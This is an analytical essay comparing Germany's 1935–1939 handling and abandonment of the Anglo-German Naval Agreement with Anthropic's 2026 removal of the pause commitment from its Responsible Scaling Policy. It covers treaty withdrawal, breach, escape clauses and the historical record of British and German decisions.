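# Withdrawing from a commitment to rivals: the Anglo-German Naval Agreement and AI developers' safety promises

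## What does it mean to withdraw from a commitment?

In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, Germany promised Britain that the tonnage of its fleet would never exceed 35% of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. On 28 April 1939 Adolf Hitler told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that the basis for the agreement no longer existed, and his government sent London a memorandum saying the same.

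In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, promised to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. Its new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted this pause commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer held back while its competitors did not, the world might become less safe.

In both cases, a competitor had promised restraint, found the promise inconvenient as the competition changed, and openly dropped it. This similarity in structure does not imply that a company rewriting its safety policy is morally like a dictatorship preparing for war.

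### Leaving, cheating and the clauses in between

A limitation treaty is an agreement between states to cap the size or type of their armaments. The 1935 agreement mainly capped size. Samuel Hoare, the foreign secretary, recorded in the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) that Germany would keep to the ratio of 35:100 "in all circumstances", whatever other powers built.

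To withdraw from a commitment is to declare openly that it no longer binds you. When the commitment is a treaty, this is also called denunciation or abrogation. Germany withdrew from the Naval Agreement in this way with its memorandum of 27 April 1939. A breach is a violation, open or secret, of a commitment that is still in force. For example, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines, but Germany began building them in 1933 and did not officially inform the British naval attaché in Berlin until April 1935.

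One act can be both a withdrawal and a violation. The 1935 agreement had no clause that let either side leave unilaterally, so on the British view Germany violated it by leaving. *German Navy* (1939), an item in New Zealand's Hokitika Guardian, carried a wire report that opinion in London held the denunciation to be "itself illicit". An act is a withdrawal if the party declares it to be one, whether or not the party had any right to withdraw. People who argue about broken promises often confuse whether a party withdrew with whether it had the right to.

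Many treaties have an exit clause that lets a party leave, usually after a stated period of notice. Four months after Hitler's speech, Britain signed a treaty of mutual assistance with Poland, which is reprinted in *The British War Blue Book*, a collection of British diplomatic papers. The treaty was to run for five years, after which either side could end it by giving six months' notice.

An escape clause lets a party suspend or loosen its obligations in stated circumstances without leaving the agreement. The 1935 agreement limited Germany's submarine tonnage to 45% of the Commonwealth's, but Germany could go as high as 100% if a situation arose which "in their opinion" made this necessary. Germany only had to give notice and discuss the matter first. An escape clause is a weak constraint if the party that wants to use it decides whether the circumstances have arisen.

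Hitler's government made a changed-circumstances plea instead of using either kind of clause. Such a plea is the claim that a commitment has lapsed because the conditions it rested on are gone. In its memorandum, Germany said that it had offered the ratio in the belief that war with Britain was excluded for all time, and that Britain had since put the agreement "out of force" by giving guarantees to states that Germany might fight. The plea is attractive to a party with no exit clause because the party needs no right to leave a commitment that it says has already ended, and it can blame the other side for ending it.

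In its reply of 23 June 1939, the British government allowed that Germany might have meant the memorandum as a statement that the agreement had lost its force, but answered that even this plea required consultation first. It also disputed which conditions the agreement had rested on. The only general change of circumstances that the 1935 notes provided for was a violent upset of the naval balance by other powers' shipbuilding, and Germany did not allege one. Parties write down some conditions and leave others unstated, and much of the argument over any changed-circumstances plea is about whether an unstated condition was essential, as the side that wants to leave tends to claim.

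### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By March 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its framework.)

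The early frameworks used if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must apply a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Its third level required, among other things, enough security that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

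Under an if-then rule, a model may reach the dangerous capability before the safeguards exist. Anthropic (2023) addressed this case with a pause commitment, promising in the first version of its policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Without that commitment, the higher levels become a list of safeguards that the company hopes to have in time.

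Treaty terms apply fairly well to these policies, though some apply in unusual ways. For example, a party that breaches a commitment it wrote itself can remedy the breach by relaxing the rule. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy updates page several occasions in the policy's first year when it did not meet the letter of its own rules. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The company reported the lapse itself, judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months.

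The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

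The power to amend serves as an exit clause. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. The notice period can therefore be zero, whereas Britain and Poland had agreed on six months.

Anthropic's reasons for the change in 2026 come close to a changed-circumstances plea. Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments had acted more slowly on AI safety than it had hoped, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for its higher levels. But it used its power to amend the promise rather than arguing, as Germany did, that the promise had lapsed of its own accord.

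By the definitions above, that makes the change a withdrawal, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many of the closer outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, though he grants that it was easy to get the impression that the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast".

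The two sides are arguing about different promises. One is the promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew openly. The other is a promise never to withdraw the first. Whether Anthropic made that second promise depends on whether we judge by the text or by the impression it left. Karnofsky is right about the text, since the 2023 policy was described there as a framework that would "evolve over time". The critics have a case about the impression, and Williams and Freund, who are otherwise fairly sympathetic to the change, say that Anthropic failed to correct it.

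### What the other side finds out

Whether a party withdraws openly or cheats matters a great deal to the other party that relied on its promise, even if it builds exactly the same ships either way, because open withdrawal gives warning. In its reply to the German memorandum, Britain cancelled the forecasts of its own future naval strength that it had been giving Germany, and asked which limits on cruisers Germany still meant to observe. A government that doesn't know about a breach continues to keep its own side of the bargain and plans its fleet on false figures.

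Suppose a battleship takes four years to build and both sides can build equally fast. If one side withdraws on the day it lays the keel, the other can lay its own the next morning and fall only a day behind. If the first side builds in secret and the other finds out after two years, the first has a two-year lead. A secret breach gains roughly as much time as the other side takes to notice it, which is why so many limitation treaties provide for exchanges of information or inspection.

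The warning is worth less than this suggests, for two reasons. It helps only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond, and a party can prepare in secret for months before it declares anything. The withdrawing party can also stop sharing the information that lets the other side see what it is doing. In the same memorandum, Germany ended its duty under a later agreement, made in 1937, to exchange information with Britain about naval building. Britain therefore lost its agreed means of seeing what Germany would build just as it learned that the limit had gone.

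The difference between withdrawing openly and breaking a promise secretly may be even greater with AI. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, everyone could read the new policy the same day, and rivals, legislators and the company's own staff could decide how to respond. If the company had kept the promise on paper but trained past the threshold anyway, outsiders would have had little evidence of it, since developers largely test their own models and report their own results. Even the developer may be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic says it was with some models that came close.

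That uncertainty lets a party evade a commitment without openly withdrawing from it or clearly breaching it. As Williams and Freund describe it, a developer has a reason not to declare a threshold reached if doing so would trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. It can avoid the declaration without lying, by reading doubtful test results generously. A commitment that is hard to leave openly can therefore push a party towards evasion that nobody else can see, which may be worse for the other side than open withdrawal.

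### Promises to rivals, to governments and to the public

The 1935 agreement was Germany's promise to a rival, Britain. If Germany withdrew, Britain was best placed to respond in kind by building more ships. Britain could also release Germany from the promise or agree to change it, and the British complaint in 1939 was that Germany had not asked it to do either.

The closest thing in Anthropic's policy to a commitment to rivals is an appendix on competitors, which was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July. Under the terms set out in Version 3.0, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match their level of safety and delay its own models until it does. This is a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if others do, or refrain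 from doing, a stated thing. It is only loosely a promise to competitors, because none of them signed it or promised anything in return, and Anthropic judges for itself whether the condition holds.

Developers also make promises to governments. Anthropic and other companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments in July 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for policies of this kind and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own policy. If a developer withdraws from a commitment, a government can legislate or make the safeguard a condition of its purchases, but it can't easily respond by training a better model right away.

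Developers also make commitments to the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, was described in its opening as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The public includes customers, employees, potential job applicants, and many people who will never use the product. Some of them can take their money or labour elsewhere, but none can release the company from its promise on behalf of the rest. A developer that wants to change a public promise therefore has nobody to negotiate with and can only announce the change.

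A commitment can have several recipients. Anthropic made the pause commitment to the public and repeated it, nearly word for word, to the British government. When the company dropped it, each could decide for itself what the withdrawal meant.

### Why a treaty can inform a company's promise

States and companies differ, but the problem of enforcement justifies comparing them. No court or police force could make Germany keep to the 35% limit. Britain had the stronger legal argument in 1939, but could only set it out in a memorandum. At the end of the memorandum, Britain asked how Germany would propose to ensure that neither country could denounce a new agreement without the other's consent, and nobody had a good answer.

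Companies, by contrast, are subject to governments, and courts routinely hold them to their contracts. But a frontier safety framework is hard to enforce in court, because the company wrote it alone, calls it voluntary and can amend it with its own board's approval. Legislation has begun to change this. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Still, a duty to publish a framework does not oblige a developer to keep a pause commitment in it, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after these rules had begun to appear.

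So in both cases no higher authority reliably enforces the promise, and anyone relying on it has to ask what the other party would lose by withdrawing. States have long asked this about one another and recorded what they expected and what happened, and Britain's records from 1935 are unusually full.

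## Why did Britain accept the naval agreement in 1935?

British ministers accepted Germany's promise because they expected the German navy to grow whatever they did, and thought a limit Germany had itself proposed was better than none. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany 108,000 tons of warships. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, which in practice ended the restrictions on German arms in Part V of the treaty. Three months later Britain agreed to a German fleet about four times as large as Versailles allowed.

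### The terms

The agreement took the form of two letters dated 18 June 1935. Hoare set out the German proposal in the Foreign Office letter, and Joachim von Ribbentrop, Hitler's envoy, replied that this account was correct. Both men called the result "a permanent and definite agreement".

The first clause defined the Commonwealth's total tonnage, on which Germany's 35% was based. The total would be the tonnage as defined by the existing naval treaties while they lasted, and the tonnage of the ships that actually existed if the treaties lapsed.

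The Commonwealth had 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), according to a Foreign Office memorandum of June 1934 cited in *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939* (Hoerber, 2009). Germany's 35% share was therefore 183,750 tons. Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, who headed the navy's ministry as First Lord of the Admiralty, gave MPs a lower figure in a written answer (Hansard, 1935). He ​calculated from the tonnage the treaties would allow Britain at the end of 1936 that Germany could have 166,163 tons of capital ships and 403,008 tons in its whole fleet.

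The ratio limited Germany and left Britain free to build. If Britain added 100,000 tons, Germany could add 35,000, and Britain's lead would still grow by 65,000. George Hall, who opened for the Labour opposition in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Admiralty Office*, complained that the German navy would expand whenever the British one did. He was right that Germany's limit was not fixed, but only Britain and the Dominions could raise it.

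Germany's pledge held whatever other powers built, so Germany could not have responded to a doubling of the French fleet by raising its ratio to 40%. Even a violent upset of the naval balance would only have let it "invite" Britain to examine the new situation. Hoare added Britain's understanding that the ratio would hold "in default of agreement to the contrary between the two Governments", so if Britain refused a change, the ratio stayed at 35%. In an exchange in Hansard's *Naval Armaments Anglo German Agreement*, a Labour MP, Mr Cocks, pressed the First Lord on what the clause on violent upsets meant and called the agreement a "very slipshod document". The letters leave a violent upset undefined, but they are clear that both governments had to consent to a change in the ratio.

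Under another clause, Germany would not insist on writing the 35% ratio into a future general treaty, provided that treaty gave it "full guarantees that this ratio can be maintained". Germany was therefore claiming the right to reach 35%, as well as accepting it as a ceiling.

In principle the 35% limit applied to each category of ship separately, and Germany could shift tonnage between categories only by arrangement with others. Submarines had a higher limit of 45%, which an escape clause could raise to 100%. But the limit for the whole fleet stayed at 35%, so Germany had to give up other ships to build the extra submarines. On the First Lord's figures, the Commonwealth's submarine allowance was 52,700 tons. At 100% of that, Germany would have had 34,255 tons more in submarines than at 35%, and would have had to give up the same tonnage in other ships, equal to about two thirds of its destroyer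 allowance. Even the 45% limit allowed 23,715 tons, enough for more than ninety of the 250-ton boats that Germany was then building.

The letters had no exit clause or end date. They also gave neither side a right to inspect the other's shipyards, as Hoare confirmed when an MP asked.

### Ribbentrop's demand

Hitler first offered the 35% limit to the British ambassador, Sir Eric Phipps, in November 1934. Phipps thought it was too much for a country with no colonies to protect, according to *Brytyjsko-niemiecki układ morski z 18 czerwca 1935 roku* (Szudarek, 2017), a study of the agreement based on the British archives. In January 1935 British officials were considering a German fleet of 178,000 tons until 1942, with only 5,000 tons of submarines. In June Britain accepted a fleet more than twice that size.

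Germany gave Britain reason for suspicion while the two sides were still arranging to meet. On 12 April it handed over its building plans for the year but left out twelve submarines, which it admitted to on 25 April. Britain protested but kept pressing for a meeting date.

The British negotiators hoped to keep the talks technical by having each side describe its building programme for 1937 to 1942, so that Britain would not have to give a direct answer on the ratio. If the Germans raised the ratio anyway, the British planned to draw the talks out. Ribbentrop ended this plan at the first meeting, on 4 June, by demanding that Britain accept 35% as fixed and unalterable. He wanted an answer by the end of the week and said that otherwise his delegation would go home. Sir John Simon, who was still foreign secretary, replied that one did not usually make such conditions at the beginning of negotiations,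 and walked out.

By the next day the British delegation had changed its mind. It advised the cabinet to accept "while it is still open", warning that Hitler would otherwise withdraw the offer and build beyond 35%. The Naval Staff, the navy's planners, recommended the same that day. A small group of ministers agreed, and on 6 June Simon told the Germans that Britain accepted the ratio as the basis for discussion, as long as it applied to each category of ship. Szudarek thinks the earlier resistance had been weak and mostly for show, since Britain had only suspended the talks and its officials kept meeting the Germans at lower levels.

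Ribbentrop may have been bluffing. He badly wanted a success, and over the next two weeks he gave way on almost every other British demand. Hitler wanted the agreement too, as the historian Hines Hall (1976) argues in *The Foreign Policy-Making Process in Britain, 1934–1935*. Britain may have had more room to bargain than its delegation believed. But ministers would have had to gamble on this just after Hitler had carried out a larger threat, over the army, and faced few consequences.

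### Why ministers said yes

Ministers had already decided that they could not hold Germany to Versailles. At Stresa in April 1935, Britain, France and Italy condemned German rearmament, but MacDonald and Simon made clear from the start that they would not consider sanctions. Hoare wrote later that nobody was prepared to stop Germany by force. Simon had told a cabinet committee in December 1934 that there would be everything to be said for refusing to legalise German rearmament if refusing would prevent it, but he didn't believe that it would. The First Lord told the Commons that "we have to face facts" (Hansard, 1935), chiefly the fact that Germany was already building outside the Versailles limits.

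This argument is sound if force and sanctions were out of the question, which was partly Britain's own decision. Once ministers had ruled them out, the realistic choice was between a German navy with an agreed limit and one limited only by Germany's money, steel and shipyards.

The British also feared that Germany would demand more later if they refused. In 1934 Hitler had asked for an army of 300,000 men, and France had refused. In March 1935 he announced one of 550,000. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935) concluded that whenever others disregarded a German offer to limit its forces, the next offer set a higher limit. The pattern was real, but it does not show that the refusals caused the increases, because Hitler might have built the larger army even if France had accepted the smaller one.

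The Admiralty had a more specific reason to be content with 35%. British and German naval experts both estimated that Germany could not reach that ratio before 1942. Britain was therefore legalising ships that Germany could not yet build, in return for a promise about what would happen once it could. The Admiralty would have preferred a lower ratio, and described 35% as the highest it could accept for any European power.

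Britain would accept a German fleet about 35% the size of its own, but not one much larger, because the Admiralty wanted a navy that could face Japan and Germany at once. The Washington Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 60% of Britain's tonnage in capital ships. With Germany at 35%, the two together would have 95% of Britain's tonnage as long as both kept to their limits. With Germany at 45%, they would have more than Britain. Hall finds that the Admiralty wanted an agreement largely because it feared Japan. Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's naval expert, was even willing to let Germany dominate the Baltic, because he thought this would make the North Sea safer and free British ships for other oceans.

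The Admiralty cared about the kind of fleet Germany built as well as its size. In December 1934 its director of plans, Captain Edward King, concluded that the most dangerous German navy would be one built to raid merchant shipping, with submarines, cruisers and heavily armed "pocket battleships" working in groups. The least dangerous would be a "balanced fleet", with the same mix of ships as the Royal Navy but fewer of them, which Britain could expect to defeat in battle. Applying the ratio to each category of ship pushed Germany towards a balanced fleet. In 1938 a German naval planner, Hellmuth Heye, reached much the same conclusion as King and criticised his own navy's building plans on that basis. The submarine clause worked against the Admiralty's aim, but the First Lord defended it to the cabinet by pointing out that the naval powers had accepted equality in submarines among themselves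 in 1930.

Ministers also meant to use the agreement as a test, assuming that Germany's attitude to it would show what Hitler intended towards Britain. But the Admiralty estimated that Germany couldn't reach the limit before 1942, so Germany could comply for the first seven years whatever it was planning, and its compliance would reveal little about its intentions. Open withdrawal would still reveal a good deal.

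Other reasons had less to do with ships. A general election was coming, and ministers did not want to tell voters they had turned down an offer to limit arms. Japan had told Britain in May that it would not attend another naval conference until the European powers had settled limits among themselves. The government also hoped a naval agreement would lead to an air pact, which it wanted more because it feared German bombers could destroy London. In March Hitler had told Simon and Anthony Eden, Simon's junior colleague, that his air force already equalled Britain's. The Air Ministry doubted this, and Eden later thought Hitler had probably lied. Hall nevertheless believes the claim did much to keep Britain in the naval talks, as a way to reach talks about aircraft.

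Szudarek finds these motives extremely hard to rank and notes that no British ministry opposed the agreement. Some supporters were still uneasy. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, distrusted German assurances but thought it better to have something on paper for the moment. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, wrote to his sister four days after the signing that the agreement "looks so good as to make one suspicious".

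### The bargain that nobody wrote down

Hitler called 18 June 1935, the day the agreement was signed, the happiest day of his life because he hoped it would lead to an alliance with Britain. In *Mein Kampf* he had argued that Germany's naval challenge before 1914 had needlessly made an enemy of Britain. If Germany gave up that challenge, he thought, Britain would become its ally and leave it free to expand in eastern Europe. He saw this as an exchange, and in his speech of 21 May 1935, which made the 35% offer public, he recognised Britain's need to dominate the seas and in the same sentence claimed Germany's right to protect its position on the continent.

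Neither letter mentions an alliance, British neutrality or eastern Europe. Craigie told Ribbentrop that Britain wanted the agreement to make wider agreements easier and that "there was no further thought behind it". The British government hoped to follow the agreement with a general naval treaty and to bring Germany back into the League of Nations, which would have tied Germany more closely to the states that Hitler wanted a free hand against.

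Both governments could therefore follow the letters exactly and still feel cheated. Britain could oppose German expansion in the east without breaking anything it had signed, but doing so would take away what Hitler believed he was getting in return for accepting the 35% limit. Germany appealed to this belief in its 1939 memorandum, calling it a "firm conviction" (quoted in His Majesty's Government, 1939). Chamberlain, by then prime minister, told his cabinet that Britain had never given such an understanding, and that he had first heard of Hitler's belief in it in September 1938.

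Hitler's sincerity about the exchange is harder to judge. Hoerber sees the agreement as a failed step towards a lasting alliance between what Hitler regarded as two Aryan peoples. Yet according to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*, Hitler assured Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of his navy, before the end of June that the fleet would eventually reach full strength and fight Britain. Perhaps Hitler wanted the alliance only while it was useful, or perhaps he was telling Raeder what an admiral would like to hear. On either reading, he did not regard the 35% ratio as permanent in the sense Hoare had used the word.

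### What France objected to

In a joint statement on 3 February 1935, Britain and France offered to revise Part V of the Versailles treaty if Germany returned to the League and joined a set of regional security pacts. Part V was the main thing they had to bargain with. In June, Britain gave up the naval portion of it even though Germany had met none of those conditions.

On 6 June Britain told the Germans that it accepted the ratio as a basis, and the next day it informed France, Italy, Japan and the United States of its plans. The American and Japanese governments were favourable, the Italians had reservations, and the French were firmly against. Lord Londonderry, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, said that the French reply had arrived before the signing but that its criticisms did not justify holding back, according to *Removes Arms Competition and Rivalry on Sea* (Papers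 Past).

The French also objected that Britain had no legal right to release Germany from Versailles on its own, because the treaty was among many states. When George Hall asked in the Commons whether the agreement breached the treaty, the First Lord answered that this was a legal point and that Hall might be asking the wrong department. In private, the First Lord considered the question purely academic. A London correspondent's article in Papers Past's *Britain and Germany* reported a feeling that Britain had incurred some dishonour by joining Germany in violating a treaty that was still nominally binding.

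Londonderry pointed out that the French fleet was about half the size of Britain's, so France would have a lead of 43% over a German fleet limited to 35% of Britain's (50 ÷ 35 = 1.43). Before 1914, he noted, the French fleet had been some 30% weaker than Germany's. George Hall replied that the Washington Treaty held France to 175,000 tons of battleships, and Germany could now have more. This is true if Germany's 35% is calculated from the older British total of 525,000 tons. On the First Lord's lower figure for the British total, Germany would have stayed about 9,000 tons below the French limit.

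Britain persuaded Germany to accept a naval limit, but the agreement also gave France a reason to drop its own. The naval commission of the French Chamber of Deputies resolved unanimously that France had recovered "complete liberty in naval matters", reasoning that France had accepted the Washington limits only because the Treaty of Versailles restricted the German navy.

The quarrel also damaged Britain's hopes for the air pact. Eden went to Paris on 21 June to repair relations, and reported that the French saw the agreement as a blow to the February statement and that no argument would change their minds. France now insisted on negotiating the air pact together with limits on armies and the pacts for eastern Europe. Britain agreed, which Szudarek holds indirectly prevented any air pact. Ministers had accepted the naval offer partly as a step towards limiting bombers, but the way they accepted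 it helped to prevent those limits.

### Whether it was a reasonable decision

Historians have disagreed about why Britain accepted the agreement since the 1950s, partly because they had different documents. D. C. Watt published what he called an interim judgement in 1956, before the British archives were open. Hall, who used the archives, credits Watt with seeing most of the complexity of Britain's motives but says he missed some of the main ones. Several departments had their own reasons for wanting the agreement, and this complexity counts against the idea that Hitler simply fooled the British.

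Éva Haraszti took the harsher view in a 1974 book that the agreement was the first act of appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Germany to keep the peace. She suggested that Simon pursued it because he wanted to become prime minister. Hall objects that she relied mostly on sources from outside Britain and repeated an outdated story about guilty men. A bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies at the University of Exeter calls her treatment superficial. But her central claim doesn't depend on Simon's ambitions. Britain did reward Germany for repudiating a treaty, two months after joining in condemning the repudiation.

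Joseph Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* (1998), judges the agreement more as the Admiralty did. He agrees that Germany could have hurt Britain most with a fleet of raiders, and that Britain gained because Germany spent the 1930s building a balanced fleet instead. This is probably the best argument for the agreement, since it concerns ships that Germany did or did not build. But Hitler wanted big battleships for their prestige and later overruled officers who asked for raiders, so he might have built a similar fleet without any promise to Britain.

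Hoerber treats the agreement as part of a consistent British policy of limiting navies by treaty and restoring Germany as an equal among the European powers. He argues that earlier historians neglected how the agreement changed and ended, and that the reasons it ended help explain why each side had wanted it. Inferring motives from the ending works well for Hitler, because in 1939 he named the condition he thought Britain had broken. It is riskier for judging the British, who had to decide in 1935 without knowing how things would turn out.

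These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because some concern the navy and others concern diplomacy. Best (1981), in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*, describes the agreement as part of the long and futile effort at naval arms control and as an important first step in appeasement. The agreement was defensible as a naval bargain, because Britain gave up limits it was not going to enforce and got a ceiling it could accept and the kind of German fleet it preferred to face.

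Britain's handling of France is harder to defend. George Hall asked why, if the offer was so acceptable, the government had not used it to call a conference of the naval powers. Ministers could answer that Japan was refusing to come and that Ribbentrop wanted a reply within the week. But Britain gave Ribbentrop its reply by 6 June and did not sign until the 18th. During those twelve days it heard France's objections, then signed without resolving them.

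## How did Germany withdraw in 1939, and what did it cost?

Hitler ended the naval agreement at least three years before his shipyards could have reached its limit, so leaving gained him almost no extra ships. He also lost little by leaving. German troops had occupied Prague six weeks earlier, and Britain had already stopped trusting his promises and was gathering allies against him. The withdrawal followed a year of threats and partial exits, and a secret breach that Britain had not discovered.

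### The 1937 agreement

On 17 July 1937 Britain and Germany signed a second naval agreement. The first had capped the total size of the German fleet, and this one set limits on the size and guns of individual ships, which diplomats called qualitative limits. A new cruiser, for example, could normally displace no more than 8,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 6.1 inches. In Part III each government also agreed to tell the other what it was building. The agreement was to run until the end of 1942 and contained escape clauses, then called escalator clauses.

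The rules came from Britain's 1936 London Naval Treaty with France and the United States. Germany would accept them only if the Soviet Union did too, according to a report in Papers Past, so Britain negotiated with both at once. Both agreements came into force on 4 November, the Press reported in *Naval Agreement Ratified* (1937). Another article of the time in Papers Past predicted that they would largely remove the "sinister element of secrecy" from naval building.

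Germany had also made a conditional commitment about heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch guns). Its 35% share entitled it to five, but it offered to forgo the last two as long as no other power laid down more ships of this class. In 1937 the Soviet Union announced that it would lay some down. Geoffrey Shakespeare, a junior Admiralty minister, later told the Commons that Germany had then informed Britain the offer no longer stood, but that it would not use its right to the two cruisers for the present (Hansard (1939)). The two governments agreed in writing that Germany could have them if it told Britain before starting work on them.

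### The false tonnage figures

While Germany was following these procedures, its navy was lying about the size of its battleships. A naval high command note of 18 February 1938, reproduced by the Nuremberg Trials Project as *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), compares each ship's true displacement with the figure Germany had given Britain. The *Scharnhorst* displaced 31,300 tons against a reported 26,000, and "F", the future *Bismarck*, displaced 41,700 tons against a reported 35,000. Both were about a fifth heavier than reported. The navy also understated how deep the ships sat in the water, which would otherwise have revealed the extra weight.

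For the next design, "H", the note lists three possible figures to report to Britain, from 43,000 to 46,850 tons, alongside the true figure of 56,200 tons. One department advised against ever reporting a higher figure than Britain, Russia or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race. American prosecutors read from the note at Nuremberg in November 1945 (transcript in PHDN, 1945).

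The lie mattered because the agreement limited Germany's battleship tonnage to 35% of the British Commonwealth's. The *Scharnhorst*, the *Bismarck* and their two sister ships together weighed about 24,000 tons more than Germany had reported. Hoerber calculates that Germany's battleships, including those under construction, actually totaled 210,482 tons. That was 40% of the Commonwealth's 525,000 tons, above Germany's limit of 183,750. At the reported weights for the four newest ships, the total would have been 184,282 tons, almost exactly 35%.

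However, two of the ships were unfinished until 1940 or 1941, and without them Germany stood at only 24%. Germany could also have returned to the limit by scrapping its two oldest battleships, which dated from 1908. The hidden tonnage therefore helped Germany more by making each ship stronger than by enlarging its fleet, since Britain was designing its new battleships to a 35,000-ton limit. Germany gained this advantage without having to withdraw from the agreement.

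### Threats and the Munich declaration

By 1938 the agreement was useful to Hitler mainly as something he could threaten to end. On 16 April Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, told the British ambassador, Sir Nevile Henderson, that the agreement had been a mistake because Germany had got nothing in exchange for it. He said Germany would build a fleet as large as Britain's if Britain was hostile.

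The Admiralty and the Foreign Office told Henderson that this was "clearly bluff", because Germany could catch up only if Britain stopped building for years. But they also told him that Britain had every interest in avoiding a denunciation, and that it was hard to conceive of any general understanding between the two countries after one. So in the spring of 1938, Germany would have lost the chance of a wider settlement with Britain by leaving.

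Hitler repeated the threat in person in September, at the Munich conference, where Britain and France agreed to let him annex the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. He told Chamberlain that if Britain meant to keep the option of intervening in a European war, the political basis of the naval agreement had gone and Germany should denounce it. Chamberlain responded by mentioning the agreement in the declaration that the two men signed on 30 September, which he waved on his return to London. Its text, read out in *Peace in Our Time* (Chamberlain, 1938), called the agreement "symbolic of the desire of our two peoples never to go to war" and promised to settle other questions between the two countries by consultation.

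Chamberlain probably hoped that Hitler would find it harder to abandon an agreement he had just praised in public. But the declaration also gave Germany its first document signed by a British prime minister that linked the tonnage limits to peace between the two countries, and Germany cited the declaration seven months later.

### The December notice

Within weeks London was receiving reports that Germany was thinking of denouncing the agreement anyway, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, used them in cabinet to argue for a firmer policy. In December Germany took the milder step of giving notice that it would raise its submarine tonnage from 45% to 100% of the Commonwealth's and fit 8-inch guns to two cruisers it was already building. Shakespeare gave its date as 13 December, while the Admiralty file that Hoerber cites has 10 December.

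Germany was entitled to do both. The submarine clause required a friendly discussion first, which took place in Berlin on 30 December. Halifax had told the German ambassador, Herbert von Dirksen, that he would treat the discussion as a test of German sincerity. A British communiqué described "the most friendly atmosphere", as the Poverty Bay Herald reported in *German Naval Plans* (1939). In private, the British concluded that the Germans had not wanted the talks to succeed. Germany afterwards confirmed both decisions and conceded only that it would add the submarines gradually.

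The Germans gave several reasons. Hoerber's references to their notice suggest that it mentioned a Soviet threat. Admiral Raeder blamed Britain's refusal to slow its rearmament, and American hostility and arms programmes, according to a report in Papers Past's *Reasons for German Naval Activity*. Shakespeare told MPs that Germany had no particular nation in mind. The clause required only that Germany think the increase necessary, so the real reason did not matter legally.

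A. V. Alexander, a Labour MP, asked whether so many submarines could be aimed at anyone except Britain and France. Shakespeare replied that the Admiralty could not agree that "the exercise of a right" by a treaty partner was a threat. It was awkward for a minister to protest against something his government had signed. Germany was thus allowed to build the weapon that had done most damage to British shipping in the First World War, and Britain had no legal ground for complaint. An article in the Daily Telegraph said that Britain would have to build destroyers and escort ships faster in response.

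The overall limit of 35% still applied. But in January 1939 Hitler approved Plan Z, a programme to build a fleet around ten battleships, and gave the navy first call on money, skilled workers and raw materials. He had ordered six battleships with 16-inch guns in December 1937. At 56,200 tons each, the figure the navy's note gives for the "H" design, those six would have totalled 337,200 tons. That would have been within the limit only if the Commonwealth had about 963,000 tons of capital ships, nearly twice what it had. To carry out the plan, Germany would have had to cheat on an enormous scale, renegotiate or withdraw. Hitler adopted it two months before Britain gave Poland the guarantee that he would blame for the withdrawal.

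### From Prague to the memorandum

On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague and what remained of the Czech lands, and Britain protested. By 20 March Reuters was reporting from Berlin that Hitler and his ministers had discussed denouncing the naval agreement but had apparently reached no decision. According to the report, carried in Papers Past's *The Next Step*, Hitler was thought to prefer enlarging the air force to show displeasure, because he could not immediately build a fleet beyond the treaty limits. If the report was right, he had considered leaving before there was any British guarantee to complain about, and had hesitated because he would gain little.

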